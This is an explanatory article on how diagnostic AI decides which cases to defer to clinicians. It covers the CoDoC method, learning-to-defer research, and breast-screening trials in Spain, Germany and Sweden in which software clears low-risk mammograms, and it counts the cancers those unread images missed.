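A low confidence score suggests that the model may be wrong, but deferral helps only if the clinician is less likely to be wrong about the same case. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) compared neural networks with 66 doctors on ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours. As the networks became less certain, the doctors' error rate rose too, but more slowly than the networks', so the doctors were more accurate than the networks on the scans where the networks were least certain and less accurate where the networks were most certain.

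A deferral rule can use this pattern only if it includes some measure of how well clinicians do on each kind of case. Chow's rule doesn't, because it assigns the same penalty to every review. Google built a system called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to estimate clinicians' performance from past cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023.

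### How CoDoC chooses which scores to defer

CoDoC is an add-on to an existing diagnostic model. It doesn't use medical images. It also leaves the model unchanged, which matters because regulators often require hospitals to use a medical model exactly as its maker supplied it. CoDoC learns from a "tuning set" that contains the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis (for example, from a biopsy) for each of a group of past patients. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it typically needs data from a few hundred patients.

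The AI score runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), so the prediction is usually least certain somewhere in between. The output is "disease" if the score is at or above a cut-off called the operating point, and "no disease" if it is below.

CoDoC first sorts the tuning patients into four groups, according to whether they had the disease and whether the clinician thought they did. It then estimates how the AI scores are distributed in each group by placing a small bump at each patient's score and adding the bumps together, which gives a smooth curve even when a group has few patients.

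It then calculates what deferral would gain or lose at each score. The user picks a weight λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC maximizes λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity, where sensitivity is the share of sick patients found and specificity the share of healthy patients cleared. Below the operating point, the AI's output is "no disease", so deferral changes the result only when the clinician disagrees. That is a gain if the patient is sick and a loss if the patient is healthy. The "advantage function" is the difference:

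**advantage of deferring = λ × share of sick patients with this score whom the clinician flags − (1 − λ) × share of healthy patients with this score whom the clinician flags**

Each share is a fraction of all the sick or all the healthy patients in the tuning set. Above the operating point, the reasoning is reversed, so deferral helps when the clinician clears a healthy patient and hurts when the clinician clears a sick one. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. Typically, it defers a middle band of scores to the clinician and lets the AI decide the cases on either side.

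Suppose a tuning set has 200 sick patients and 9,800 healthy ones, and λ is 0.5. Among patients scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, clinicians flagged four who were sick and 49 who were healthy. The advantage is 0.5 × 4/200 − 0.5 × 49/9,800, or 0.0075, so CoDoC defers these cases to a clinician. Among patients scoring below 0.1, clinicians flagged one who was sick and 98 who were healthy. The advantage is −0.0025, so CoDoC accepts the AI's output, even though a clinician found a sick patient in that range whom the AI missed.

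Smoothing is the main difference between CoDoC and an earlier method. In 2022, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of German breast screening, searched directly for the cut-offs that worked best on past cases. With few patients, many pairs of cut-offs do equally well on the tuning set, and the search gives no reason to prefer one. CoDoC's smoothed curve avoids this problem because it crosses zero at definite points. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better with a small one.

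### Why the best rule still accepts errors

An invented example with 10,000 patients and three bands of scores shows what such a rule does to silent errors.

| AI score | Patients | AI errors per 1,000 | Clinician errors per 1,000 | AI errors | Clinician errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 48 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 200 | 120 | 300 | 180 |
| High | 500 | 50 | 90 | 25 | 45 |

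To minimize total errors, the service should give each band to whoever makes fewer errors in it, which means deferring only the middle band.

| Bands deferred | Share of patients deferred | Total errors | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 341 | 341 |
| Middle | 15% | 221 | 41 |
| Middle and high | 20% | 241 | 16 |
| All | 100% | 273 | 0 |

Deferring the middle band is justified because clinicians make fewer errors there than the AI does, not because the AI is uncertain. If clinicians made 250 errors per 1,000 cases there instead of 120, deferral would add 75 errors, and the AI should decide those cases even though it gets a fifth of them wrong.

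The best rule leaves 41 silent errors. The 25 in the high band are false alarms, which further tests would soon reveal. The 16 in the low band are sick patients whom the AI cleared. Clinicians reading all 8,000 cases might find 10 of those patients, but they would miss the other six and raise 42 false alarms, for a total of 48 errors. The rule therefore misses 10 diagnoses that clinicians might have caught, because catching them would add a larger number of false alarms.

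Counting all errors equally is a poor choice for screening. Ignoring clinicians' time, a service that considers a miss worse than 4.2 false alarms should defer the low band as well, but this would take 800 reviews for each extra patient found. CoDoC's λ lets a hospital give more weight to misses, but its basic formula has no term for the time a review takes. Dvijotham and colleagues say the system can also include a penalty for deferral.

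### Results on past cases

The largest breast-screening test used records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with this double reading, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% at the same false-negative rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

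| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

These figures, from the 2022 preprint, imply a somewhat smaller drop in false positives, of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women. The saving in labour is large either way. If each deferred case needed about 2.1 reads, CoDoC deferred roughly a third of the women's cases, and nobody would have read the mammograms of the other 17,000 women.

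At 68.3% sensitivity, the combined system missed about 131 of the 414 cancers, compared with 134 for double reading. Some of these cancers were probably not visible at screening. The 131 include both cancers in accepted cases and cancers that clinicians missed after deferral, so anywhere from a few to most of them could be silent errors. The researchers could count the missed cancers only because they had more than three years of follow-up.

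Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the version that deferred to one reader as more accurate than double reading. It raised fewer false alarms but would have missed about 13 more cancers.

In a US test on 7,074 examinations from a New York hospital, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer human reads. Sensitivity was 96.7% for both, which is consistent with finding 29 of 30 cancers. But the researchers counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. A woman whose cancer the radiologist missed would often have had no biopsy in that time, so the test would have counted her as healthy. If CoDoC also cleared her, its answer would have counted as correct. This short follow-up makes the high sensitivity weak evidence that accepted cases were safe.

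For tuberculosis, the researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each judged who needed a laboratory test. For three of the AI systems, adding CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% compared with the AI alone, with a radiologist reading the X-rays of one in every three or four patients. Sensitivity fell by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, which the researchers treated as no worse because their test allowed a difference of up to five points.

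CoDoC did not help the other two AI systems, which were the most accurate. To find out whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer cases in up to ten separate score bands and trained it on the test data itself. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely beat the AI alone. The radiologists must sometimes have been right when these systems were wrong, but the AI score was almost no use for identifying those cases.

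All of these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil called the research "purely theoretical" and said in 2023 that they were working with outside partners to evaluate it. Nobody appears to have published a prospective test since, or reported using CoDoC to decide patients' care. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the system by its original results. The field as a whole has comparatively few prospective studies of people and machines making clinical decisions together, according to *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025).

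### Training the model and the deferral rule together

CoDoC uses an existing diagnostic model without changing it. Computer scientists have also tried to train a model to take into account the strengths of the person it will work with. They call the general problem learning to defer, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it.

The best-known method comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They give a classifier one extra output, "defer", and train it on cases for which they have both the true answer and the expert's answer. Training always rewards the true answer, and rewards "defer" only when the expert was right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the classifier learns the ideal rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to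 be right as the classifier.

Training everything together helps most when the model is too simple or has too little data to do well on every case. If an expert reads one group of patients perfectly, a model trained with the expert can leave that group to the expert and fit only the rest, whereas a model trained alone has to fit all the patients and may do badly on everyone. In 200 simulations of this kind, Mozannar and Sontag's method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a system that trained separate models of the answer and of the expert.

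They also tested it on chest X-rays, with a simulated expert who did better when the image showed a medical device. The joint method again performed best. Most X-rays did not show the disease in question, so the model was very confident whenever it answered "no". The simplest alternative, a threshold on the model's own confidence, therefore never deferred those answers, and every disease the model missed was a silent error.

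Joint training may leave a model very bad at judging the patients it has learned to leave to the expert, so an error in the deferral rule could do more harm than it would with an ordinary model. The training may also fail to find a good rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that Mozannar and Sontag's training objective can miss a perfect division of labour even when the model is capable of one.

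Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, use two stages instead. They train 50 networks on the same diagnosis, then feed the 50 probabilities and two measures of uncertainty into another small network, which either gives a diagnosis or defers. For fluid around the lungs, this method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for Mozannar and Sontag's, at the same F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct).

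The saving comes with more silent errors, about 26 per 1,000 patients instead of 12. Both methods were right on 96% of the cases they accepted, but the new one accepted about twice as many. Liu and colleagues had no clinicians' opinions to learn from, so they gave every deferral the same penalty. As a result, the method learns when the AI is unsure rather than when a clinician would do better.

Their experiment also shows why agreement between models is poor evidence of safety. All 50 networks agreed on every chest X-ray, including the ones they got wrong, so a rule that deferred cases on which the networks disagreed would have deferred none.

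Later tests have had mixed results. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods, including Liu and colleagues', with five ordinary measures of uncertainty. They used about 101,000 photographs of the retina, roughly 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. As the learned methods deferred more images, their accuracy on the images they kept rose at first, then fell once one method had deferred 15% of images and the other 40%. Small changes in the penalty for deferring caused large jumps in the number of images deferred.

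Liu and colleagues' method had also learned a shortcut, mostly deferring images with glaucoma whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, the method tended to defer correct outputs and accept wrong ones. Several of the ordinary measures did better. But they judged every method only on the cases it accepted, so the study doesn't show which would work best with real doctors.

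Sun and colleagues found no benefit from the classic method in their chest X-ray test, but did much better after adding a third option, in which a radiologist decides with the AI's output in view. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, compared with 92.3% when radiologists always had the AI's help, and the system sent 38% of cases to a person. The rule did just as well when its only input was the name of the disease, so it had apparently learned which reader was best for each disease without learning to spot difficult images. The test used only 324 X-rays. It also pooled the radiologists' answers into one, so it can't show how the system would work with any particular radiologist.

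### When more referrals make results worse

In the three-band example, total errors rise from 221 to 273 if clinicians also take over the high and low bands. Konuk and colleagues found the same pattern with real doctors. As they referred more of the uncertain cases to doctors, the combined results improved up to a point and then got worse. Their data covered 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries, and about 14 doctors had assessed each examination.

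The best share of cases to refer to doctors was about 5% with one kind of network and about 40% with another. It also tended to be higher at unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines, which makes sense if the AI is less reliable there. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined system's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of doctors or AI alone, and it took 75% less of the doctors' time.

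These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers report the best results over all possible shares, while a hospital has to choose its threshold before it knows the answers. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new setting, and they recommend collecting local data to adjust it.

### What limits CoDoC

CoDoC treats all patients with the same AI score alike. If the AI gives a typical healthy breast and an unusual cancer the same score of 0.02, CoDoC must either accept the AI's result for both or defer both to a clinician.

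The score captures some differences between patients indirectly. In the UK data, the AI raised many more false alarms than the human reader among women over 70. CoDoC deferred these women's cases more often, although it was not given their ages. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but it was still lower than the human reader's.

The method also assumes that clinicians will keep behaving as they did in the tuning set. It is partly reassuring that CoDoC improved the sensitivity, specificity or both of every individual UK reader, including those whose opinions it had not learned from. But those readers were reading ordinary screening lists and did not know that an AI had deferred a case, and clinicians may behave differently when they know. A radiologist reading an X-ray for tuberculosis may also notice another disease, and this benefit is lost when CoDoC accepts the AI's result.

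Finally, CoDoC needs local tuning data with enough sick patients. Dvijotham and colleagues report improvements at a new US site after tuning on only 40 cases, but so few cases provide little information about rare misses. The New York tuning set had 26 cancers. Even if none of them scored below a given cut-off, as many as 11% of all cancers there could, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Smoothing the curves makes the cut-off more stable but adds no evidence about cancers that score below it.

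The tuning data also go out of date. Deferral bands fitted to the 2016 scores of Google's mammography software, for example, would have been wrong by the time of the London trial. To fit new bands, a hospital needs recent clinician opinions across the whole range of scores, but once CoDoC is in use, clinicians no longer read the accepted cases. An audit sample would supply some of those opinions, but slowly. In the three-band example, 400 randomly chosen patients from the low band would include, on average, fewer than one of the 16 whom the AI had wrongly cleared.

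## Breast screening in which low-risk images get no human reader

The tests of CoDoC used old records, so no patient's care depended on the rule. Radiologists in Córdoba, Spain, tested a system on women as they came in for screening. In this system, software clears nearly two-thirds of women without anyone opening their images. During the trial, however, other radiologists read every image that the software had cleared, which gave a rare direct count of silent errors.

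### The Córdoba trial

The AITIC trial ran from March 2022 to January 2024 and included 31,301 women. *Nature Medicine* published the results as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The team assessed each woman's images in two ways. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read them independently and without AI. Under the AI strategy, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal and got no human reader. Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help.

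Transpara accepted 63.6% of cases as normal without a human reader. It could not recall a woman by itself, so every error it made in those cases was a missed cancer. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the paper, gives the main counts.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a human reader | 31,301 | 11,384 |
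| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found by this strategy only | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard readers found. Of these, 11 were among the 19,917 unread examinations, a rate of 5.5 per 10,000. With so few cancers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10 per 10,000. The other 13 must have scored 8 or higher, since all the read examinations did, so two radiologists read them with the software's help and still passed them.

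The software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, gives a more flattering comparison in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), with 11 cancers missed using Transpara and 54 missed without it. That comparison leaves out the 13, but even with them included, the AI strategy missed fewer cancers (24 against 54).

But leaving images unread does not explain the extra cancers. Subtracting the 11 from the standard readers' total shows how each strategy performed on each group of examinations.

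| Cancers found | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 8–10 (11,384 examinations) | 187 | 228 | +41 |
| Scores 1–7 (19,917 examinations) | 11 | 0 | −11 |
| All | 198 | 228 | +30 |

AI support helped radiologists find 41 more cancers in the images they read, but the programme lost 11 cancers in the low-risk images that no radiologist read. If the software had only removed the low-risk examinations, without helping radiologists read the rest, the programme would have found about 187 cancers. That is 5.6% fewer than standard reading, and the trial had set 5% as the largest acceptable loss. With AI support and two radiologists reading the low-risk images as well, the programme might have found 239.

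The 11 cancers were hard to see. In 91% of them, presumably 10 of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, according to ScreenPoint Medical. So a single reader would have found about six on average.

### More recalls, and a difference between types of image

Reports of the trial differ on whether recalls stayed within the acceptable limit. Allegretto wrote in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate achieved noninferiority, meaning the trial had ruled out an unacceptable increase. According to the paper's abstract, the recall rate did not achieve noninferiority. The limit was a relative increase of 5%, and recalls rose by 14.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%, so even the low end of the interval was above the limit.

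The published percentages imply about 1,720 recalls instead of 1,500. The programme would have recalled about 220 more women to find 30 more cancers, and some 190 of those women did not have cancer. The additional recalls had roughly the same yield as the standard recalls, about one cancer for every seven or eight women recalled.

Nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in women who had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a set of thin slices. The reported workload reductions imply about 9,150 unread tomosynthesis examinations and 10,760 unread ordinary mammograms. That is about 9.8 known silent errors per 10,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and 1.9 per 10,000 unread ordinary mammograms. If the risk were the same for both types, nine or more of the 11 cancers would occur in the tomosynthesis group only about 2% of the time.

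The software may be worse at reading slices, or radiologists may see more in slices and so have caught errors that would have stayed hidden in a flat image. The trial can't separate these explanations. In the trial, the trade was less attractive for tomosynthesis, where the two strategies found about the same number of cancers. Nearly all of the 30 extra cancers came from ordinary mammograms.

### PRAIM's "normal" tag and safety net

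A German study, PRAIM, was much larger than AITIC, but radiologists still read every image. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany two radiologists read each examination, and if either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses whether to recall the woman. In PRAIM, each radiologist could choose to read an examination in ordinary software or in a viewer from the Berlin company Vara. Several Vara employees were among the paper's authors.

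The viewer had two AI features. One tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" because the model classified them as highly unsuspicious. The tag appeared in the worklist before the radiologist opened the images.

The other feature, the safety net, covered the 1.5% of examinations that the model rated most suspicious. At first, the viewer did not show the radiologist that an examination was in this group. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, the viewer displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

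Vara's viewer showed 2,233 of these alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077. The alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

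The safety net catches a radiologist's confident mistakes but not the model's. If the model tags a cancer as normal, the safety net gives no alert, and only a radiologist who looks carefully at the image can find the cancer.

The Vara-funded 2022 study behind this design, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a single radiologist working with the software on past examinations. The table shows how the results change with the "normal" threshold when the safety-net threshold is fixed, at two sites that had supplied no training data. The first column is the share of known cancers that the software was set to keep out of the "normal" group.

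| Cancers to keep out of the "normal" group | Examinations cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Radiologist alone | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |

The researchers highlighted the 97% setting, which by design puts about three in every 100 known cancers in the "normal" group. The combined system still did better than a radiologist working alone because the safety net added more detected cancers than the "normal" tag lost. However, the data included only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer that both radiologists had missed could not count against the software.

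### Whether the tag made readers less watchful

In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or 1.7 per 10,000. In the control group, neither radiologist used the AI viewer for the final report. The software still scored every examination in that group, so researchers can compare how the two groups handled tagged examinations.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
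|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found 36 instead of 20. One explanation is automation bias, in which they looked less carefully because they saw the tag. The reading times fit this explanation, with a median of 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

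However, tagged examinations are mostly easy ones, which radiologists might read quickly anyway. The researchers could measure times only in the AI viewer, so they don't know how long the same images would have taken without a tag. Radiologists who had stopped looking would presumably recall fewer women, but the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of tagged women than the control group did. In more than half of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other could catch a careless reading. Given the sizes of the groups, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 20 against 25 about one time in 15.

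The bigger problem is that radiologists decided which examinations went into which group, often after seeing the tag. Some read all their tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as that the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once. But a radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination could also have switched, which would have moved a cancer from the AI group to the control group. The 20 and the 25 are therefore weak evidence about attention in either direction.

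The same habit affects PRAIM's main result. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that compares examinations that had the same pair of readers and the same tag status, giving most weight to combinations in which AI use was neither very common nor very rare. After this adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers and 37.4 recalls per 1,000, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 in the control group.

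The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The adjusted result may well be right, and it held up in several checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI. But it depends so much on a statistical model that it is less secure than a result from a randomised trial. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies and found larger and more precise gains in the non-randomised ones, as one would expect if confounding had inflated them.

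### A simulation with the tagged examinations left unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations. They reclassified all of these as normal and treated any recalls and cancer diagnoses that had followed as if they had not happened.

| Compared with the control group | AI group as it was | Tagged examinations unread |
|---|---|---|
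| Cancer detection | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Recalls | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Examinations to read | no change | −56.7% |

Detection falls only slightly, because the AI group loses just 20 of its 1,679 cancers. Even if a watchful reader would have found 36, the loss would be about 0.14 per 1,000 women, compared with an estimated gain of 1.0. Recalls fall a lot because radiologists had called back many women with tagged examinations and found very few cancers. Across both groups, these examinations led to 68 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about seven in the study as a whole.

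As in Córdoba, though, the gain and the loss have different causes. The safety net would catch the same cancers whether or not radiologists read the tagged examinations. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as well if they no longer read the easy majority. They might do better, because they would have more time and the higher share of cancers might keep them alert, or they might tire faster.

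Like the AITIC trial, the simulation can count a cancer in an examination that would go unread only if a radiologist saw the cancer. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which was long enough to complete the records of cancers found at screening but too short to learn which of the cleared women would later be diagnosed with cancer.

### Cancers that both the software and the readers miss

When screening misses a cancer, the woman gets a normal result, and the programme learns of the cancer only if she later finds a lump, has another scan or comes back for her next screen. Programmes routinely count interval cancers, those found before the next screen, because they are the main evidence of what screening has missed.

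The interval cancer count is an imperfect measure of error. Some interval cancers were too small to see at the last screen, or weren't there yet. To separate these from oversights, radiologists re-examine the old images, knowing where the cancer was later found. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covered 119 Swiss cases. Reviewers judged 37 potentially missed and found no sign of cancer in the other 82. The count also leaves out some errors, because a slow-growing cancer can be missed at one screen and found at the next.

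A Norwegian study suggests how many interval cancers might be among the examinations that Transpara would clear. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of Transpara on the last screening images taken before 46 interval cancers were diagnosed. Two radiologists had read all of these images at the time. The software gave 19 of the 46 a score of 1 to 7. When three radiologists reviewed those 19, they saw nothing at the cancer site in 12, subtle or non-specific signs in six, and an obvious cancer in one.

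The 46 cancers came from a screening round in which the software could process about 30,700 examinations. The software is designed to score about 70% of examinations from 1 to 7. If it did so here, the 19 interval cancers amount to roughly nine per 10,000 low-risk examinations. These would be in addition to the cancers that radiologists find in such images, which numbered 5.5 per 10,000 in Córdoba. The estimate is rough because it uses data from another country and another version of the software, but it suggests that AITIC's 11 cancers may be less than half of the cancers that went undetected in the unread examinations.

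Reading the low-risk images again would have caught the 11 misses of the first kind but few of the 19 in Norway, because two people had already looked at those images and passed them. A programme that stops reading low-risk images is therefore responsible for the first kind of miss, but it would have had most of the second kind anyway.

AITIC's interval cancers can't show which strategy is better, because each woman was screened with both, and an interval cancer would be one that neither had detected. To compare the strategies on this measure, researchers have to assign different women to each.

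### MASAI, where one reader stayed

A Swedish trial called MASAI, which included 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022, used the same version of Transpara as AITIC but had at least one radiologist read every examination. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. In the control group, the usual two readers worked without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI-supported method cut the number of readings by 44.3%.

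Their interim results on about 40,000 women in the AI group show what the single reader contributed.

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The top row is the group that Córdoba left unread. The single readers found 2.0 cancers per 10,000 there, almost the same as the 1.9 that two readers found in Córdoba's unread ordinary mammograms. The Swedish readers could see that the score was low, which may have lowered their count. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence them, hoping they would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high ones.

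The same cut-off, scores of 1 to 7, covered 76% of examinations in Sweden and 64% in Spain. The Swedish programme starts at age 40, which may explain part of the difference. As with the software whose threshold the NHS had to reset in London, a cut-off may not clear the same share of women in a new programme as it did elsewhere.

The Swedish readers also took into account symptoms that women reported, information that isn't in the images. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A programme in which no human reads low-risk images needs another way to act on these reports.

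After two years of follow-up, the main result was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), as Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. It did not show a reduction, since the data are compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes Gommers as saying that the trial was not powered to show superiority. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced it as "Fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers against 93.

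Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than in the control group, at 80.5% versus 73.8%. This is weaker evidence of fewer misses than it appears, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It goes up when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That is about 76 more, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screen or, in some cases, never have caused harm.

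MASAI is good evidence that one reader with AI support does not miss many more cancers than two readers without it, but it did not test leaving images unread. The possible effect of doing so is close to the limit of what such a trial can detect. In Córdoba, the 11 cancers in unread examinations amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them had appeared as interval cancers in a programme like the Swedish one, they would have raised its interval cancer rate by 20%, the full margin that MASAI allowed.

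Lång told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the Swedish team is running Transpara on the control group's images and reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible. This could show how many women went on to have cancer after two unaided radiologists cleared them, when Transpara would have cleared them too.

### What a delayed diagnosis costs

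The software missed cancers in 11 women in Córdoba, but the standard readers found them. In routine use, no one would have read these images, and each woman would have received a normal result. The programme invites women every two years, so the cancer could have grown for up to two years unless the woman noticed it first. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 interval cancers among US women with earlier breast surgery or markers left from a biopsy, diagnosed a median of 239 days after the negative screen. Eight of the 18 were found as a lump, and the software had given eight of the 18 a low score.

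During the delay a tumour may grow or spread to the lymph nodes, and a woman who might have needed a small operation may need more extensive treatment and be less likely to survive. Lång and colleagues note that interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, but this comparison exaggerates the harm of overlooking a cancer. Fast-growing cancers are more likely to appear between two screens, so interval cancers would be more dangerous on average even if readers made no mistakes. Moshina and colleagues cite evidence that interval cancers with nothing visible on the earlier images tend to have worse features than those that readers overlooked.

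The harm from a silent error therefore varies widely with how fast the cancer grows. A slow-growing cancer found at the next screen may need much the same treatment as it would have needed earlier, but a year's delay can matter a great deal if the cancer is aggressive. The reports on AITIC describe most of the 11 cancers as subtle but don't cover how they would have developed, so any estimate of the years of life that could be lost would be a guess.

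Many of the extra cancers that AI finds are ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some would become invasive, but others never would, and women treated for those are harmed for no benefit. In Córdoba, the reported percentages fit 174 invasive and 54 in situ cancers under the AI strategy, compared with 158 and 40 under the standard one, so 14 of the 30 extra cancers were in situ. The share was similar elsewhere, at 22 of 41 in MASAI's interim results and roughly 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000 in PRAIM.

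### Whether the low-risk images are worth reading

Even without counting in situ cancers, the AI strategy in Córdoba found 16 more invasive cancers than standard reading did, after subtracting those it missed in the unread images. If a programme had to choose between these two strategies, cancer detection would strongly favour the AI one, though it would also cause about 190 more false alarms.

A programme can use AI to help its radiologists and still have them read the low-risk images. It would then have to weigh the 11 cancers against the time needed to find them. If two radiologists each read all 19,917 examinations at 50 an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, they would spend about 800 hours in total, or 72 hours for each cancer. A single reader, who might find six of the 11, would spend 66 hours for each. The Swedish figures give about 100 hours. A radiologist would therefore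 spend roughly two working weeks on low-risk images to bring forward one diagnosis, and would also recall some healthy women.

Whether that is too much work depends on what else the radiologist would do with the time. If there are enough radiologists, two weeks' work may seem worthwhile to find a cancer that might otherwise go untreated for two years. But if women wait months for a scan, or screening sessions would otherwise be cancelled, the same hours could prevent more harm elsewhere. PRAIM's safety net used radiologists' time far more productively, finding one cancer for every 11 alerts.

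Software can also reduce the number of readings while a person still reads every image. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. In their main design, the software replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. If the software recommended a recall and the human readers did not, radiologists looked again. The service actually carried out these second looks, which found 11 more cancers. The rest of the design was simulated, and the simulation suggested a reduction of up to 31% in readings. That is about half the reduction in Córdoba, but one human reader could still catch a confident mistake by the software. The researchers don't yet have data on interval cancers.

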